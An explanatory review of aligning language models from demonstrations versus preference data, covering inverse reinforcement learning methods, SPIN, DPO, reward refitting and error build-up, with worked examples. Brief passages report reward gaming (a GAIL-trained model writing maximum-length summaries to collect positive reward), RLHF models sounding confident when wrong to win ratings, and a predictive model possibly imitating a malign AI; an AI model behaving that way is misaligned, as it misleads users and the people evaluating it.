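Sun and van der Schaar regard repeated adversarial training as too unstable and expensive for language models, so in practice they fit the reward once and then freeze it. The obvious way to fit it would be to compare demonstrations with the original model's outputs. But people and stronger models have recognisable habits of wording and format, and a discriminator could reward those habits instead of good answers. Sun and van der Schaar therefore train an SFT model on the demonstrations first and compare its outputs with those of the original model, $\pi_0$. The ideal reward is then

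$$r(y) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$$

If the SFT model matches the demonstrators, this is the same as the ideal reward from comparing the demonstrations themselves with $\pi_0$.

Suppose $\pi_0$ gives A and B equally often and the demonstrators give A 60% of the time. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.5) - \log(0.4/0.5) = \log 1.5$. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preference judgements yields the same gap when 60% of people prefer A, so training on either reward has the same result. With a KL penalty towards $\pi_0$, training multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the model gives A 60% of the time, as the demonstrators do. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98.3% of the time.

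The two kinds of reward part ways when the starting model is uneven. With a frozen reward, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1-1/\beta}\; p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy equals the demonstrators' distribution, whatever the starting model $\pi_0$ was. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the change from $\pi_0$ to the demonstrators. If $\pi_0$ gives A 80% of the time and the demonstrators give it 60% of the time, that change is towards B. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then gives B more than 99.9% of the time, although most demonstrators chose A. With the same $\pi_0$ and $\beta$, a preference reward from people who favour A 60/40 would instead raise A's share to 99.6%.

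Sun and van der Schaar want this exaggeration, which they call extrapolation, because it could make a model better than its demonstrators. If the original model is often rude and the demonstrators seldom are, going further than they do in the same direction removes the remaining rudeness. But optimising the reward exaggerates changes in taste as well as changes in quality.

They also use the reward without a KL penalty, by sampling several responses from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example where the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, picking the best of ten gives A unless all ten samples are B, so the user sees A about 99.9% of the time.

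### Refitting the reward

A frozen reward keeps favouring A however often the model already gives it. Refitting the reward corrects this, because the discriminator compares the demonstrations with the model's current output. If the model gave A 98.3% of the time, the new rewards would be −0.49 for A and 3.16 for B, which would push the model back towards B.

Suppose each update is the best policy for the current reward with a penalty of strength 10 for departing from the previous policy. Each update then multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\text{gap}/10}$, where the gap is A's reward minus B's. Starting from an even split, A's share develops as follows:

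| Updates | Reward fitted once | Reward refitted before every update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 57% |
| 30 | 77% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 60% |

The model happens to reach the right share after ten updates with the frozen reward, but then overshoots it. With the refitted reward, the model approaches 60% and stays there.

Refitting also reverses the effect of a fixed KL penalty. If the penalty ties the model to an evenly split reference model while the reward keeps adapting, A's share settles at 55% for $\beta = 1$ and 59% for $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ now brings the model closer to the demonstrators, because only the penalty keeps it from matching them.

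These results assume that the discriminator is always optimal. Ghasemipour and colleagues make the same assumption when they state that their procedure converges to the expert's distribution. The updates must also be small. If developers fully trained the model at $\beta = 0.1$ before each refit, it would swing from nearly always producing A to nearly always producing B. Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move the policy, mainly to protect it from noisy estimates. A discriminator may memorise a small set of demonstrations and penalise good responses that the demonstrators could easily have written.

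### When the reward sees only a few features

A discriminator can correct only the differences it can detect. Early IRL methods often defined the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods generally fail to recover the expert's behaviour unless the features are very well chosen, because the policy has to match the expert only on those features.

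If the demonstrators write retirement speeches of either about 100 or about 160 words, and the reward depends only on a speech's length and squared length, maximum-entropy IRL matches the mean and variance of length. The result is the same wide bell curve, centred at 130 words, that the forward KL gave when the model itself had to be a bell curve. Here the model could represent both groups, but the reward contains no information that there are two. The most common length under this curve is one that hardly any demonstrator chose, so IRL does not always seek peaks.

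The reward also doesn't depend on what the speeches are about. If the demonstrators tell many different stories, a model that always tells the photocopier story can get just as much reward, provided its speeches have the right lengths. The rest of the objective then determines how varied the stories are. An entropy bonus spreads the model over all possible stories, including ones that no demonstrator would tell. A KL penalty keeps the reference model's proportions among speeches of the same length. Without either, the objective doesn't prevent the model from settling on one story, even if the reward is refitted.

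A neural network reward can depend on many more features than length, but IRL may still fail to preserve diversity in features the network doesn't distinguish. If the reward responds to tone and format but hardly to plot, IRL can match the tone and format of the demonstrations and still lose most of their plots.

### Turning demonstrations into pairs

Developers can build preference pairs from demonstrations alone, so the two kinds of data are not strictly separate. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, the demonstration is the preferred response and the model's own answer to the same prompt is the rejected one. According to Sun and van der Schaar, SPIN trains on these pairs with a DPO-type loss, generates new answers with the updated model and repeats the process. Sun and van der Schaar also test a simpler version that applies DPO once, using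 the original model's answers as the rejected responses.

Suppose the model initially gives answers A and B equally often, while demonstrators choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. In 30% of pairs, A is the demonstration and B is the model's answer; in 20%, the reverse is true. In the other half, the two answers are the same, so those pairs have no effect on DPO training. A is therefore the preferred answer in 60% of the remaining pairs, as if 60% of labellers had preferred it. With enough pairs and full training, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ raises A's share to 98.3%, while $\beta = 1$ raises it to 60%.

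More generally, if the demonstration and the model's answer are independent draws, the chance that $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ is the demonstration in a pair containing both is

$$\frac{p(y_1)\,q(y_2)}{p(y_1)\,q(y_2) + p(y_2)\,q(y_1)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $\log(p(y)/q(y))$, which is also the reward from an ideal discriminator. Sun and van der Schaar object that DPO-type methods depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which a discriminator does not need. But the model holds exactly for these pairs, so both methods estimate the same reward from the same data.

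SPIN repeats the process, which is a form of refitting. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, training at $\beta = 1$ reaches the demonstrators' 60/40 split in one round and stays there. Full training at $\beta = 0.1$ overshoots to 98.3% A and then swings to B in the next round, so the result depends on stopping each round early. Datasets with one demonstration per prompt have the same problem as preference pairs with a single label, because the demonstration wins every comparison.

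The labels in these pairs also differ from human preferences because nobody has compared the two responses. The demonstration is labelled as preferred even when the model's answer is better. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this limits SPIN to the quality of its demonstrations. But developers can make new pairs as the model changes without new human judgements, because the demonstrations remain a fixed target. With human preferences, checking the reward against the model's latest answers requires new labels, or a reward model that already scores those answers correctly.

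## What experiments with inverse reinforcement learning show

Experiments provide some evidence that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) preserves diversity better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They provide much less evidence on how IRL compares with preference training in diversity, because the studies that compared the two measured only answer quality.

### Adversarial text generation before 2022

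Researchers trained text generators against a discriminator several years before they used IRL to align large language models. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. In 2017, Yu and colleagues proposed SeqGAN, a GAN for text, as an alternative to maximum likelihood training, which uses the same loss as SFT.

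A GAN's sentences may be better than an ordinary model's only because they are less varied, so it is hard to tell whether the GAN improves on ordinary training. Lowering an ordinary model's sampling temperature also raises quality and reduces diversity. Suppose a GAN scores 70 for quality and 30 for diversity, while an ordinary model scores 60 and 50. Neither is better on both measures. But if the ordinary model scores 72 and 35 at a lower temperature, it beats the GAN on both.

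*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compared ordinary models with GANs across a range of temperatures. The ordinary models reliably achieved better combinations of quality and diversity, on both synthetic data and long texts. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion using scores that combine the two properties.

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) later adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to text. It treated the whole text as a single action and had the discriminator give it one reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues say this method improved on maximum likelihood training. Their own experiments are the main evidence on IRL and diversity in language models.

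### IQLearn compared with SFT

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Google's T5, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and on XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries. They also fine-tuned Gecko, one of Google's PaLM 2 models, on GSM8K, on summaries of Reddit posts and on 285 million examples of English-to-German translation.

For each task they plotted performance against diversity, which they measured with Self-BLEU. They measured performance by accuracy in mathematics, BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarisation. ROUGE counts the n-grams that a summary shares with a reference.

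On T5, the IRL method IQLearn performed slightly better than SFT on both tasks, with the clearest gains in mathematics. The gain in diversity was larger, but the paper shows Self-BLEU scores only in plots, so the direction of that gain is clearer than its size.

A simpler way to get more varied outputs is to add an entropy bonus to SFT, which rewards the model for being uncertain about each token. But on GSM8K, a larger bonus sharply reduced SFT's accuracy, and on XSum, a weight of 0.1 ruined large models' summaries. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that IQLearn does better because it takes the rest of the response into account and so can spread probability over whole responses.

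The researchers varied PaLM 2's sampling temperature, the test that the early GANs had failed. IQLearn improved on SFT on all three tasks, and its performance advantage was greatest at low temperatures. But SFT supplied some of the best available combinations of accuracy and diversity. These were among the less accurate but more diverse combinations, so SFT may be as good as IQLearn or better for someone who wants the most varied answers and can tolerate more mistakes.

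A separate translation test measured only quality. The researchers trained models with different weights $\lambda$ on IQLearn's temporal-difference penalty and generated translations with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step. SFT ($\lambda = 0$) scored 32.3 BLEU on the test set, while $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight that did best on separate development data, scored 34.6. All the other weights they tried, from 0.05 to 1, also beat SFT.

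IQLearn was also more robust with little data. On the smallest subsets of XSum, the SFT model's summaries got worse as training continued, while IQLearn's did not. Adding an entropy bonus did not give SFT the same protection. This is encouraging because SFT is most likely to narrow a model's outputs when it has few demonstrations, but these learning curves show only the summaries' quality, not their diversity.

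### How to interpret the gain in diversity

Some of the extra variety may come from IQLearn's objective, because its penalty can make even an ideally trained model's outputs slightly more varied than its demonstrators'. GSM8K and XSum provide only one reference answer per prompt, so they can't show whether IQLearn brought the models' variety closer to that of human answers or pushed it higher.

Self-BLEU also leaves some doubt as a measure of diversity, since it captures wording and not meaning. It's also unclear whether it compares several answers to one prompt or answers to different prompts, because the paper describes it as the self-similarity of generated examples. On XSum, the paper also measures the entropy of each token, but this doesn't compare meanings either. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are easy to calculate but can't show whether the added diversity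 would help in later stages of training, for instance by giving human raters more distinct answers to compare.

The experiments compared IRL with SFT and included no model trained with RLHF or DPO, so the paper's claim that IRL has clear advantages in "retaining diversity" holds only relative to other ways of imitating demonstrations.

### Adding the model's own samples

The results so far come from the offline version of IQLearn, which uses only demonstrations. The online version also applies the temporal-difference penalty to text the model generates. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the online version with the smallest T5 model on GSM8K. Accuracy hardly changed, but diversity increased considerably.

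The online objective adds the same samples to the model's distribution and the demonstrators' distribution, then compares the two mixtures. Because the mixtures share these samples, the objective penalizes the model less for differing from the demonstrators. The increase in diversity may therefore partly reflect looser imitation, and without a human baseline it is hard to know how much of the new variety is useful.

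Generating samples makes online training much slower than SFT. For the smallest T5 model, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds and an IQLearn update took 196, but generating a batch of samples took another 443. At this size, online training therefore takes more than three times as long per update as SFT, while offline IQLearn takes almost the same time as SFT. For the 3-billion-parameter model, an offline IQLearn update took about 30% longer than an SFT update.

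Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that online training adds little accuracy because a language model can't take back a token. In robotics, training on an agent's own mistakes can teach it to recover from them. The researchers illustrated this with a simple simulated task in which an agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction. When the agent could return to its path, online IQLearn's success rate was over 11% higher than the offline version's. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch, which used the same IRL method earlier, adds a special token that lets a language model change an earlier choice.

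Using the model's own samples in training also made the inferred reward more informative. The researchers ranked generated responses by the reward implied by each model's logits and compared the ranking with standard performance metrics. On Reddit posts, the rank correlation with ROUGE-1 was 0.64 for online IQLearn and −0.05 for SFT. In translation, the correlation with BLEU was 0.43 for IQLearn and −0.05 for SFT. On GSM8K, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.17 for IQLearn, perhaps because accuracy depends on the final number alone, while the reward covers the whole solution.

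### The instability of GAIL

GAIL, the adversarial method in the study, was much harder to train. For T5, the researchers had to start from a model already trained with SFT, so that its outputs resembled the demonstrations. On XSum, adding the SFT loss to GAIL's objective improved the results considerably. The researchers found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, and their PaLM 2 comparisons cover only IQLearn and SFT.

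Part of the difficulty is that a language model determines when its response ends. If the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model can learn to stop immediately and avoid them, while positive rewards can teach it to keep writing and collect more. The researchers used positive rewards. Without the SFT loss, a T5 model often wrote summaries of the maximum permitted length, which lowered their ROUGE scores.

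This instability limits what the study can show about IRL in general. IQLearn is a modified form of SFT that trains without a discriminator, so its success is weak evidence about adversarial IRL.

### Rewards from demonstrations and from preferences

Sun and van der Schaar avoided adversarial training by fitting their reward once. They tested this method on the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The researchers trained GPT-2 to be harmless and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be helpful, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models.

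The first experiments used methods that need only one stage of training. After SFT on GPT-4's demonstrations, GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-4 on harmlessness, but Gemma scored lower than GPT-4 on helpfulness. DPO did better on both tasks when it used the demonstrations as preferred answers and the original model's outputs as rejected ones than when it used the dataset's preference labels. SFT on the dataset's preferred answers brought hardly any improvement. Much of the demonstrations' benefit may have come from their quality, since GPT-4 probably wrote better answers than those in the preference data.

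Sun and van der Schaar attribute the shortfall on helpfulness to SFT's tendency to cover everything the demonstrator does, since helpful answers vary more than harmless ones. Their scores can't confirm this, because Gemma may have been too small to write answers as good as GPT-4's, and an average score doesn't show how a model spreads its probability over good and bad answers.

The researchers then compared several ways to build a reward. They sampled up to 50 responses from the SFT model, kept the one with the highest reward, and checked how often it beat a response generated without random sampling. These are the percentages for the harmlessness task:

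| What the reward distinguishes | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT outputs from original outputs | 59.4 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| The same, calculated exactly from the models' probabilities | 62.6 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Demonstrations from original outputs | 40.1 | 31.1 | 19.3 |
| Demonstrations from SFT outputs | 39.9 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Human-preferred answers from rejected ones | 56.5 | 71.0 | 73.5 |

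The reward that compared the SFT model with the original model did better than the reward based on human preferences. With the two rewards that used GPT-4's demonstrations directly, choosing from more responses led to worse choices. This fits Sun and van der Schaar's warning that a discriminator may learn to recognise the demonstrator's style instead of good answers.

GPT-4 also compared the selected responses. On harmlessness, it rated the response selected with the IRL reward better in 42% of comparisons and the one selected with the preference reward better in 23%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness, the figures were 32% for the IRL reward and 38% for the preference reward. The two kinds of reward therefore selected answers of similar quality. On helpfulness, responses selected with either reward beat those from SFT alone in at least 93% of comparisons. On harmlessness, selection with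 the IRL reward also outperformed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which repeatedly trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers. Best-of-50 selection with the IRL reward scored 2.33, compared with 1.77 for three rounds of SPIN and 1.70 for the demonstrations.

None of these tests measured diversity. Keeping only the highest-scoring response can severely narrow the output, so the selection that improved quality may also have removed much of the SFT model's variety, whichever reward was used.

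### PARED

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) kept refitting the reward as the model changed. They called their method Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED). Its discriminator receives only eight features of a response: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and its length. Developers can therefore inspect how much each feature contributes to the reward.

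Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from language models. For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for adults and once for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B on these 4,000 answers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. These are the percentages of non-tied comparisons that the trained models won:

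| Method | Qwen, from original model | Qwen, after SFT | Gemma, from original model | Gemma, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | – | 50.1 | – |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as reward | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

PARED worked best on Qwen as a second stage after SFT. Without SFT, it did worse than SFT alone. After SFT, it scored higher than DPO, but this lead is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly (83.0–88.2 for PARED and 78.9–84.7 for DPO) and the researchers didn't compare the two models' answers directly. On Gemma, simply maximising the two ratings worked better than PARED.

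PARED looked stronger when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen won 64.6% of comparisons after PARED alone and 57.9% after SFT alone. In another test, with 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 on different prompts, the win rate was 71.7% after PARED alone and 56.1% after SFT.

The DPO baseline used the GPT-5.1 demonstrations as preferred answers and earlier outputs from Qwen as rejected answers, with no human preferences. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning from demonstrations and can't show whether demonstrations are better than preference labels.

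It also measured only quality. The trained models answered at temperature zero, so each gave one answer per prompt, with no repeated samples to compare. The reward gives little reason to expect diversity on a single prompt, because the discriminator compares the overall pattern of features. A model could match that pattern across thousands of prompts while still giving the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated.

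Wiliński and colleagues measured how far the distribution of the eight features in the model's outputs was from that in the demonstrations, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. When Qwen started from the original model, PARED reduced this distance from 0.065 to 0.020. When it started from the SFT model, the distance rose from 0.008 to 0.024, with a large increase in the length mismatch. The version of Qwen that won the most comparisons in the table thus moved away from its demonstrators during PARED training. In theory, refitting the reward should bring the model closer only if the discriminator is nearly perfect, and PARED's can detect only simple differences in the eight features.

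The researchers also used the PARED reward to choose among 16 responses from another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen response beat a random alternative in only 58% of non-tied comparisons. The 16 candidates varied little, and the researchers consider this a plausible reason for the small gain, since a reward can improve the choice of answers only if the answers differ.

### Related methods from 2025 and 2026

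In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its responses have the same average features as the demonstrations. The features are the internal activations of a frozen language model, so the method uses far more features than PARED and doesn't need a discriminator. On coding and translation, it was more accurate than SFT and matched reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

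It also achieved a lower cross-entropy on held-out demonstrations than either alternative. This is indirect evidence about diversity, because lower cross-entropy means a smaller forward KL, which increases when a model stops producing some of the demonstrated answers. The method therefore probably didn't improve accuracy by dropping many of those answers. However, cross-entropy also falls when a model predicts common answers better, so it can't replace a comparison of repeated samples, which the paper's abstract doesn't report.

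Other recent methods have different goals. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) infer a separate reward for each of seven categories of harm and adjust it to the difficulty of the task. Their abstract reports better safety than all the baselines with no loss of usefulness, but it gives no result on diversity. Wiliński and colleagues describe two more methods. RARO, by Cai and colleagues (2025), trains a critic on pairs of expert and model answers to teach reasoning without an automatic checker. VARL, by Damani and colleagues (2026), combines a checker with a discriminator so that correct answers also keep other qualities of the demonstrations. Neither description mentions an effect on diversity.

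### An indirect comparison with preference training

A result for "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) may come from preference pairs rather than demonstrations, depending on how broadly a study defines the term. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for example, counts RLHF and DPO as IRL methods too, because both infer an objective from human feedback.

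In the narrower sense, the best evidence comparing IRL with preference training comes from combining two studies of Reddit summaries. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries of the same post far less varied than SFT did. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IQLearn usually combined quality and diversity better than SFT. Together, these results suggest that IQLearn would produce more varied summaries than RLHF. The studies used different models and measures, but RLHF reduced diversity so much that IQLearn would probably keep some advantage in a direct test.

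The same reasoning doesn't apply to Sun and van der Schaar's method, because selecting answers with a reward fitted once can reduce their diversity about as much as selecting them with a preference reward.

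## The limits of alignment from demonstrations

A model can reproduce the variety in its demonstrations and still give bad answers. It may go wrong partway through a long response, or still have a small chance of giving a harmful one. Training on preference judgements can help with such problems, but it brings back the risk of narrowing the model's range of outputs.

### How errors build up

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to continue only text written by demonstrators, but in use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Demonstrators seldom make a mistake and then correct it in the text, so the model sees few examples of recovery. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model that has drifted doesn't detect its error and keeps reasoning from it.

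The result that mistakes can grow with the square of the length goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The classical argument assumes a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation. Suppose the model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it is still in situations the demonstrator would reach. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

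$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If mistakes compound, an error rate of one in a thousand allows about 20 bad tokens in a 200-token speech and 80 in a 400-token speech. If the model recovered immediately from every mistake, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. A model can often recover when writing text, since an odd adjective need not ruin the rest of a speech.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer a stronger reply. The SFT loss already measures how well the model matches the demonstrator's complete texts. If training chooses from $|\Pi|$ possible models and one of them matches the demonstrator exactly, then with probability $1-\delta$ the chosen model satisfies

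$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of mismatch between distributions. If every response gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $D_H$. With a million possible models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.06, whether the responses have 20 tokens or 2,000.

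This guarantee depends on scoring the response as a whole. If each token can earn a point and the demonstrator's choices vary, keeping the total loss below a fixed number of points can still take a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the response's length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, length made no difference for a simulated walking robot and little difference for small language models, though the language results were less clear.

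The requirement that some available model match the demonstrator is more restrictive. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without such a model, next-token training can amplify errors in proportion to the response's length. For example, if the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the demonstrator, training on 1,000-token responses may choose a model whose squared distance is around 0.1. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness. A different estimator avoids it in theory but takes too much computation to be practical. The weakness may matter, for example, when a small model imitates a much stronger one.

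*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) derives another bound for such cases. It assumes that the student produces any given partial text at most a fixed number of times as often as the teacher does. This assumption fails if the student produces text that the teacher never would.

Researchers can also directly measure how divergence builds up. *DistillLens* (2026) measures a student's total divergence from its teacher on text the student wrote, and compares it with the total expected if every step began from the teacher's text. If the expected total over 200 tokens is 1 and the actual total is 1.3, the student's own text has increased the divergence by 30%.

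### How far inverse reinforcement learning helps

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator shows what to do in situations the model reaches, and tested it on two video games. To use DAgger on a language model, people would have to continue the model's unfinished answers, including the bad ones, and repeat this as the model changed.

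Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids this labour because its learned reward can score the model's own text. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents IRL as an answer to the quadratic bound, using a method that refits the reward as the model changes. The researchers tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter model for Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and reported better results than with SFT or self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

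These gains don't show that IRL reduced the build-up of errors. Zeng and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage over SFT comes from training on self-generated text and from the reward model's ability to generalise, and either could explain their results. A low reward also shows only that a response was unlike the demonstrations, not what the right continuation was. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' experiments, training on the model's own samples made its outputs more varied but hardly more accurate.

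### Harmful answers that demonstrations leave possible

Demonstrations show what to do but not which plausible alternatives are worse. Suppose people ask how much of a medicine to take. Demonstrators give two safe answers, A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and never give H, a dangerous dose. After SFT, a model gives A 59.94% of the time, B 39.96% and H 0.1%.

By the usual measures, the model imitates the demonstrators extremely well. The forward KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model is 0.001, and the collision ratio is 0.998, so the model's answers are almost exactly as varied as people's. Yet in a million conversations it would recommend the dangerous dose about 1,000 times. Someone who asked 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

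More demonstrations would lower H's probability, but slowly, because each demonstration of a safe answer pushes down H's logit with a strength equal to that probability, here 0.001. At the start of DPO training with a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, a preference pair that marks B as better than H pushes H's logit down with a strength of 0.05, however rarely the model gives H.

Suppose the preference data also compares the safe answers, with 60% of labellers choosing A over B and 99% choosing B over H. Starting from the SFT model, the optimal policies are:

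| Training | A | B | H, per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.9% | 40.0% | 1,000 |
| Preferences, $\beta = 1$ | 69.2% | 30.8% | 8 |
| Preferences, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98.9% | 1.1% | effectively 0 |
| Equal rewards for A and B, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.0% | 40.0% | effectively 0 |

Preference training at $\beta = 0.1$ removes the dangerous answer and nearly removes a safe one. The last row shows that training can remove the dangerous answer without suppressing safe ones. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is acceptable, the safe answers keep the same proportions relative to one another.

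Demonstrations can teach safe behaviour if they cover dangerous requests. Sun and van der Schaar's SFT model scored well on harmlessness after learning from GPT-4's answers. But they obtained answers to only 25,600 of the 42,500 training prompts, because a content filter blocked the rest. The missing prompts probably included many of the most harmful ones, where a good example would have been most useful.

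IRL and SPIN can create negative examples by sampling from the model. In the medicine example, though, only one sample in 1,000 would contain H, so most of the negative examples would be safe answers treated as bad only because the model produced them. People who deliberately look for dangerous outputs can find H sooner and label it as dangerous.

### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

For the medicine question, a model that never gives H is better than one with a little more variety. Average measures of diversity or fit give little weight to rare answers, but a single such answer can cause severe harm. The risk of that harm is the strongest reason to want some narrowing.

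Narrowing the range of outputs can also improve honesty. In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is "yes". It would do better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, because a user who sees only one "yes" or "no" can't tell that the assistant is uncertain.

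But when people disagree about values, a minority view isn't an error to remove. The same paper shows that following the majority can even lower average benefit. Suppose everyone values one answer at 1, while people value another at 10 in 40% of evaluations and at 0 in the other 60%, where they miss its merits. Most comparisons favour the first answer, although the second is worth 4 on average.

Giving equal rewards to all acceptable answers would protect minority views in principle, but someone has to decide which answers are acceptable. GX-Chen and colleagues also found that training often settled on one of two equally rewarded answers. Demonstrations do not automatically represent the public either. According to *Open Problems*, about half of the evaluators OpenAI reported on in 2022 were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Demonstrations from this group would preserve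 the variety of its own views.

A model could also describe several positions in one answer. This gives each reader more variety than a single one-sided answer chosen at random, though repeated samples would be more alike. Diversity across samples matters more when the user asks for a single story, recommendation or decision.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) succeeds when the model writes as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator's speeches average six out of ten, a perfect imitator's speeches will too, and the training objective does not favor better ones.

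A model can sometimes outperform its demonstrators by cancelling out their individual mistakes. Suppose each demonstrator answers a factual question correctly 60% of the time, and the wrong answers are scattered. A perfect imitator is also right 60% of the time at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always gives the most common answer, which is correct. This improves accuracy but removes all variety from the answers. If most demonstrators shared a misconception, using temperature 0 would make the model wrong every time.

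This may partly explain why GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-4 on harmlessness after learning from GPT-4's answers. But the comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 refused or filtered some of the harmful test questions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes another way past the ceiling. A developer could show a predictive model the start of a research project and ask what the researcher would have written a year later. The paper argues that careful prompts of this kind could produce human-level and slightly superhuman work. One danger is that the model might instead predict the output of another AI system, perhaps a malign one, without the user realising it.

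Training on preference judgements raises the limit that demonstrations set on answer quality, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But *Open Problems* cites a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Training on such judgements may therefore reward answers that only look better.

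### Stating what the model does not know

A demonstrator may know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a longtime colleague of Maria's writes a speech for her retirement and mentions that she joined in 1994, a date the prompt doesn't give. SFT on this speech raises the probability of that year, but it also teaches the model to include a starting year in retirement speeches. The model may then invent a year when asked for a speech about someone else.

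Diversity scores can make invented details look like a success. Sixteen speeches with different invented years and anecdotes are more varied than sixteen that leave a blank for the user to fill in. The demonstrator could write "I don't know when she joined" wherever the model lacks the information, but would first have to find out what the model knows. That is much harder for an expert's answer to a medical question than for a speech, where the demonstrator can check whether the prompt contains a date.

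Preference training can discourage false statements only if the judges notice them. A judge who checks facts can rate an invented date below an omitted one, a comparison that a demonstration alone can't provide. But *Open Problems* warns that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that their confidence can get them better ratings. It adds that a reward model may learn to favour confidence itself if the base model's confident answers are more often correct.

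### Demonstrations and comparisons at equal budgets

Writing a good answer usually takes more effort than choosing between two, but the difference in price varies. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to create mathematics data at \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per comparison. For human work, they cite estimates from different projects of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison. These estimates imply that a demonstration costs about 0.7 to 1.5 times as much as a comparison, although the paper puts the ratio between 1 and 2.

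They then asked how to divide a fixed budget of training examples between SFT and preference training. In more than 1,000 training runs, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from none to all. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. For each task, the demonstrations and preference data either both came from people or both came from models.

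With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, SFT followed by preference training worked best, often with about three comparisons for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. But in mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

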